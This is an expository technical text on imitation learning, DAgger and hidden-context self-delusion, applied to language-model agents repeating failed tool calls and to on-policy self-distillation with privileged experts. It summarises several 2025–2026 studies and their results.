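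A small density ratio, over context as well as history, also narrows the gap, because the recordings then include recoveries from the learner's mistakes. Leaving past actions out of the input is a weaker safeguard, since the learner can often infer them, and it removes useful information. In the bandit, a learner that does not know which arm it pulled cannot learn from the payoff, so without its past actions it would pull the best arm 20% of the time, the same as chance. *ActMem-VLA* (2026) instead uses the history of actions as a memory to guide an already trained policy. This is reasonable when past actions show how far a task has progressed, but risky when the expert chose them using something the learner cannot see.

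The icy road example meets none of these conditions. The remedies for copying might make a clone react better to what it sees, but they cannot teach it that its own decision to carry on is not evidence about the road.

If recording is still under way, two easy changes would help more than a different network. Someone can note the frost each morning, which makes the context available for training even if the car never has access to it. The car can also disturb the driver's braking slightly, as DART does, so that the recordings include some of the learner's likely mistakes.

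## Applying the procedure to language-model agents

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and each token depends on all the text before it. An agent built on such a model alternates between actions, such as running a search or editing a file, and the observations that come back. With x for the task description, its input at turn t is

hₜ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

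The agent is therefore a history policy. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) defines its state as this history. A robot's designer can leave past actions out of the input, but doing so for a language-model agent would mean editing the transcript.

DAgger suits language-model agents better than it suits cars, because a half-trained agent can fail harmlessly in an isolated copy of a codebase, and the expert is usually a stronger model that can label any transcript quickly. There are also plenty of mistakes to correct. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 96% of its runs on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and in 79% on another, and that it did not recover reliably.

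### An agent's own error as evidence

Suppose an agent has to change a setting on a server that reads one of two files, and the task description does not say which. The agent learned from transcripts of engineers who knew. A run might go like this:

1. The agent writes that the server reads the first file, and changes the setting there.
2. It restarts the server, which behaves as before.
3. It writes that it must have mistyped the setting, and edits the first file again.

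When an engineer wrote the opening sentence, it was nearly always true, so if a restart changed nothing, the cause was usually a typing error. The agent's sentence is only a guess, but the model continues as if an engineer had written it. This is the same self-delusion as in the two-box example, with the agent's own words as the past action. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and announces cheeseburgers again when asked again.

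### Repeating a call that has just failed

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied how a failed tool call affects an agent's next step. The experiments used six small models from four families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan damaged correct calls in fixed ways, for example by dropping a required argument, so that every model faced the same failures. Gumaan then measured how much the log-probability of the damaged call changed once the transcript contained that call and its error message.

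The failed call became more likely in every model. Its log-probability rose by 17.38 on average, or about 1.03 per token, which multiplies each token's probability by 2.8. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. If the models always picked their most probable token, they would have repeated the failed call word for word in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the attempt. This rate differed greatly between model families, at 27–43% for the three SmolLM2 models and 0–3% for the other three.

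Part of the effect could be a general tendency to write anything that resembles the transcript. To check, Gumaan recorded a different wrong call as the failure, with its own error message, and scored the original call. In the two models tested, this substitution removed 13.7 of an average increase of about 18.9, so most of the effect depends on that exact call being in the transcript. The true proportion is probably higher, because the substitute shared most of its tokens with the original. The correct call also became more likely after a failure, but by only 4.3 on average.

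Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement left 83% of the increase in place, so the call's presence alone causes most of the increase, and the error message adds a little. When models repaired Python programs, the interpreter's messages instead made a repeat slightly less likely, but the program's presence in the transcript had an effect about 60 times as large.

This looks more like copying than a mistaken belief. The bandit clone gave too much weight to its own choices, but it still lowered its estimate of an arm after each failure. These models barely responded to the failure, and a longer error message that named the right argument made no measurable difference. The study therefore shows latching but doesn't test whether hidden context causes it.

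Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own actions on 24 tasks, with up to six steps each.

| What the model sees after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| A description of the error, without the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
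| Nothing, because the failed step is deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |

Deleting the failed step was worst because it restores the input that produced the failure, and a model that always picks its most probable token then repeats the failed step. Some repeats in the top row can therefore occur without copying, since the failed call was already the agent's most probable action. Blocking repeats did not increase the number of solved tasks. In one run, the model kept its invalid call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction increased the number of solved tasks, but its effect on repeats could have been due to chance.

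Within each model family, the effect was smaller in the larger model. The study does not establish whether the effect occurs in the far larger models that now run most serious agents.

A shorter history can also help. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that errors in a model's history lead to further errors, and that a model that saw only its most recent turns kept working correctly for longer. That task needed no older information, but an agent that has to remember which files it has already searched cannot discard its history as freely.

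### Letting the expert finish the run

All these fixes change the transcript but not the model. The alternative is to train the model on transcripts that contain its own mistakes. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, began by measuring how far a cloned agent drifts from the expert. They converted whole histories into vectors and compared the learner's with the expert's at each turn. The distance rose sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept growing, even though the learner had trained on that expert's runs.

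Their method, on-policy expert corrections, works as follows:

1. The learner starts work on a software bug.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the expert takes over and finishes the run.
3. The run stays in the dataset only if the finished patch passes the unit tests.
4. A filter removes repetitive runs, such as those with the same action three times in a row.
5. The learner trains to predict the expert's turns. Its own turns remain in the input but are not targets.

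Only the expert's first turn follows a history that the learner produced alone, so the method loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee. In exchange, every run finishes in a state that the unit tests can score.

The larger learner had 32 billion parameters and had already cloned 2,000 runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues.

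| Further training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, with the learner's own turns also as targets | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

Training on about 3,000 runs in each case, the learner solved 20 more issues out of 500 when corrected runs replaced a third of the expert's. Nearly all of that gain disappeared when the learner also trained on its own turns, even though every run had passed the tests. The repetition filter removed under 4% of the runs, but leaving them in lowered the score by 3.6 points. On a smaller benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, a learner with 7 billion parameters improved from 13.3% to 17%, but scored 11% without the filter.

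The expert saw only the learner's history and was not told that a different model had written the first part, so it had no hidden context to leak. The unit tests do contain hidden information, but filtering on them should not cause self-delusion. After any history, the filter favours the expert actions that most often led to a passing patch, averaged over everything the history does not determine. This is closer to training on cost-to-go than to copying an expert who knows the answer.

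### Mixing learner and expert turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn the expert acts with probability β, which shrinks over the rounds, and it labels the history whether or not it acts. The training step appears to use only the runs from the latest round, whereas standard DAgger uses those from every round. In a second version, modelled on AggreVaTe, the learner starts each run and the expert finishes it.

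The expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The learners had 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained on 2,338 software tasks. The scores are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified issues that the researchers could run.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
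| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the learner completes each run alone and the expert supplies probabilities for every token. Turn-by-turn mixing solved 17 or 18 more issues than on-policy distillation at each size. Reinforcement learning used only 293 of the tasks, so its low scores can't be fairly compared with those of the other methods.

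Mixing helped most at the start, when a weak learner acting alone soon gets stuck. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller learner solved 20 of 100 test issues with mixing and 13 with on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues also measured the divergence between learner and expert on the learner's own histories. As one would expect from covariate shift, the cloned learner's divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 with more training, while divergence with mixing stayed near 0.10.

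They also report fewer repetitive loops, which accounted for 23% of the runs that ended without a patch, compared with 44% for on-policy distillation. But both agents submitted a patch on about 98% of issues, so these percentages represent roughly two looping runs compared with three.

Here too the expert saw only what the learner saw, so its actions reveal no hidden context and mixing does not distort the labels. Both software studies therefore test whether the procedure corrects ordinary covariate shift over histories, and they provide no evidence about hidden context.

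A stronger expert may still know things the learner does not, such as how a particular library behaves. Formally, this knowledge is not hidden context, because the expert's labels depend only on the history and a large enough learner could reproduce them. But it may have a similar effect on an unfamiliar codebase if the learner copies a confident edit without knowing the fact behind it. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) points out that an expert can also be less reliable on the learner's histories than on its own.

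### An expert that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the learner and the expert are copies of one model. The learner gets a problem and writes an attempt. The expert gets the same problem, a worked solution r and the attempt so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the expert's. This procedure is DAgger on histories with r as the hidden context and β = 0.

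Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* that the earlier result for the log loss also holds here. The best learner follows π_on, and the mutual information between the expert's next token and r remains as loss.

*PAST* (2026) shows that a learner may learn little from a perfect expert. The task is to write T binary digits that are all the same. The expert knows one random digit and writes it every time, so it always succeeds. That digit is unrelated to what the learner has written, so the learner matches the expert best by tossing a fair coin at every position. With ten digits, the learner succeeds 0.2% of the time.

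Cloning the expert's own runs would solve this task, because a learner that repeats its first digit always succeeds. The hidden digit is only a plan, like the choice of side when passing an obstacle, so past actions are legitimate evidence about it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the learner on the informed expert's runs, while also training the expert to earn reward and stay close to the learner.

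Unlike the hidden ice, the answer in a worked solution is determined by the problem itself, so a strong enough model could work it out, or memorise it for the training problems. Yang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) that training pushes the model towards memorising, because each update pulls it towards one particular solution. These pulls cancel on average, but their effects can build up over a real training run. Their trained model began to mention a "reference solution" that it had never received. Its accuracy peaked within the first 10–20 training steps, then declined as these mentions became more common.

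The gap between learner and expert also stopped shrinking in their experiment, but it shrank steadily when the expert was a separate model that saw only the learner's input. This fits the hidden-context account, but the two experts were different models, so they differed in more than the information they had. The proposed remedy uses reward to determine whether each token becomes more or less likely, and uses the informed expert only to set the size of the change.

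### Why the full solution can be a poor guide

*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) compares an expert that sees the whole worked solution with one that sees only the first half of the reasoning, without the final answer. Seeing the whole solution helped most when it was 256–512 tokens long. For longer solutions, the advantage turned negative, reaching −9.1%. The expert with the whole solution solved 90% of problems within four tries when solutions were under 128 tokens, but only 9.09% when they were 768–1,024 tokens.

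In Zhang's explanation, the learner's attempt gradually departs from the reference, but the expert continues to favour the reference's ending. Late in a long attempt, the expert gives high probability to tokens that make sense only to someone who knows the answer, so the learner learns to jump to a conclusion. Measurements of the two models' probabilities support this, since they disagreed more towards the end of an attempt and on longer solutions.

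The drop for the longest solutions is weaker evidence. The 9.09% and the 9.1-point deficit both equal about one eleventh, so that group may contain very few problems. Elsewhere in the study, Zhang limits outputs to 1,024 tokens. If the same limit applied here, it would cut off some long answers.

The proposed correction starts from the half-informed expert and adds part of what the full solution changes:

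log q_λ = log q_half + λ · (log q_full − log q_half) − C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the half-informed expert and λ = 1 the fully informed one. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and one is the start of the final answer. If the half-informed expert gives it 20% and the fully informed one 80%, then λ = 0.6 gives it 57%. The target still depends on information the learner lacks, but less strongly.

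Averaged over seven benchmarks, the corrected method scored 70.3, compared with 67.9 for the full view, 65.2 for the half view and 58.2 for the untrained model. The mathematics results are less convincing because the two published scores match different values of λ in a separate comparison, 0.8 for one benchmark and 0.6 for the other. At the default of 0.6, the method scores 71.6 on the larger benchmark, barely above the full view's 71.0. Unsupported jumps to the answer did become rarer, averaging 7.5 per checkpoint compared with 13.0.

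### Changing only the information

The clearest test of the hidden-context account changes what the learner or expert knows and keeps everything else the same. *DAPD* (2026) leaves the informed expert unchanged and gives the learner's side of the comparison a full written answer too. This reduced the learner's unfounded confidence without hurting performance. *DOPD* (2026) gives extra information to the expert alone, the learner alone or both. When only one of them had it, results improved slightly at first and later got worse. When both had it, the learner improved less than with ordinary on-policy distillation. Giving both the same information during training therefore helps diagnose the problem but does not fully solve it, because the learner will not have that information when it is used after training.

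Hossain and colleagues tested where the expert's information matters. They cut off learners' attempts at various points and let the model continue with or without the solution. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. When the original attempt had succeeded, it did so 99% of the time with the solution and 95% without it. An unrelated solution did not help. About 70% of ordinary training therefore takes place on histories where the expert relies heavily on information the learner cannot see.

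OASIS trains only on attempts that reached the right answer. It improved an 8-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 0.14 for standard self-distillation. However, OASIS also samples about 16 times as many attempts per training step, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of hidden context. In the two smaller models, over 60% of ordinary attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, so part of the gain may also come from training on finished attempts.

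The extra information may also contribute less than it seems to. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) included an expert that was given no solution but could reason at length during training, while the learner answered directly. Training with this expert raised accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 1.7 for an expert given the answer to a different problem, 2.4 for one given a full reasoning trace and 3.1 for one given a polished solution. When the learner produced long reasoning during training instead of short answers, training with the same solutions made it worse than the untrained model. That change also altered how much of each attempt the expert scored, so the result does not cleanly test either account.

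If an expert gets extra information, it should be something the learner could find for itself. *VC-OPD* (2026) compares several kinds of extra information given to experts answering questions about images. The experts that answered best did not necessarily train the best learners. Hints about what to look for in the image worked better than answers or reasoning, because the learner could recover the same details by looking. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) similarly ranks information as riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

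This matters more for agents, because they act on every step. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that self-distilled agents could end up worse than the untrained model, because they had learned the expert's steps without the information those steps relied on. The paper's alternative gives the model extra information on tasks where the model's own attempts provide little to learn from. It then trains the model on reward, both with and without that information, rather than training it to match a copy of itself that has the information.

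As in the tiger problem, the agent with two settings files would not learn to check which one the server reads unless the expert also had to check.
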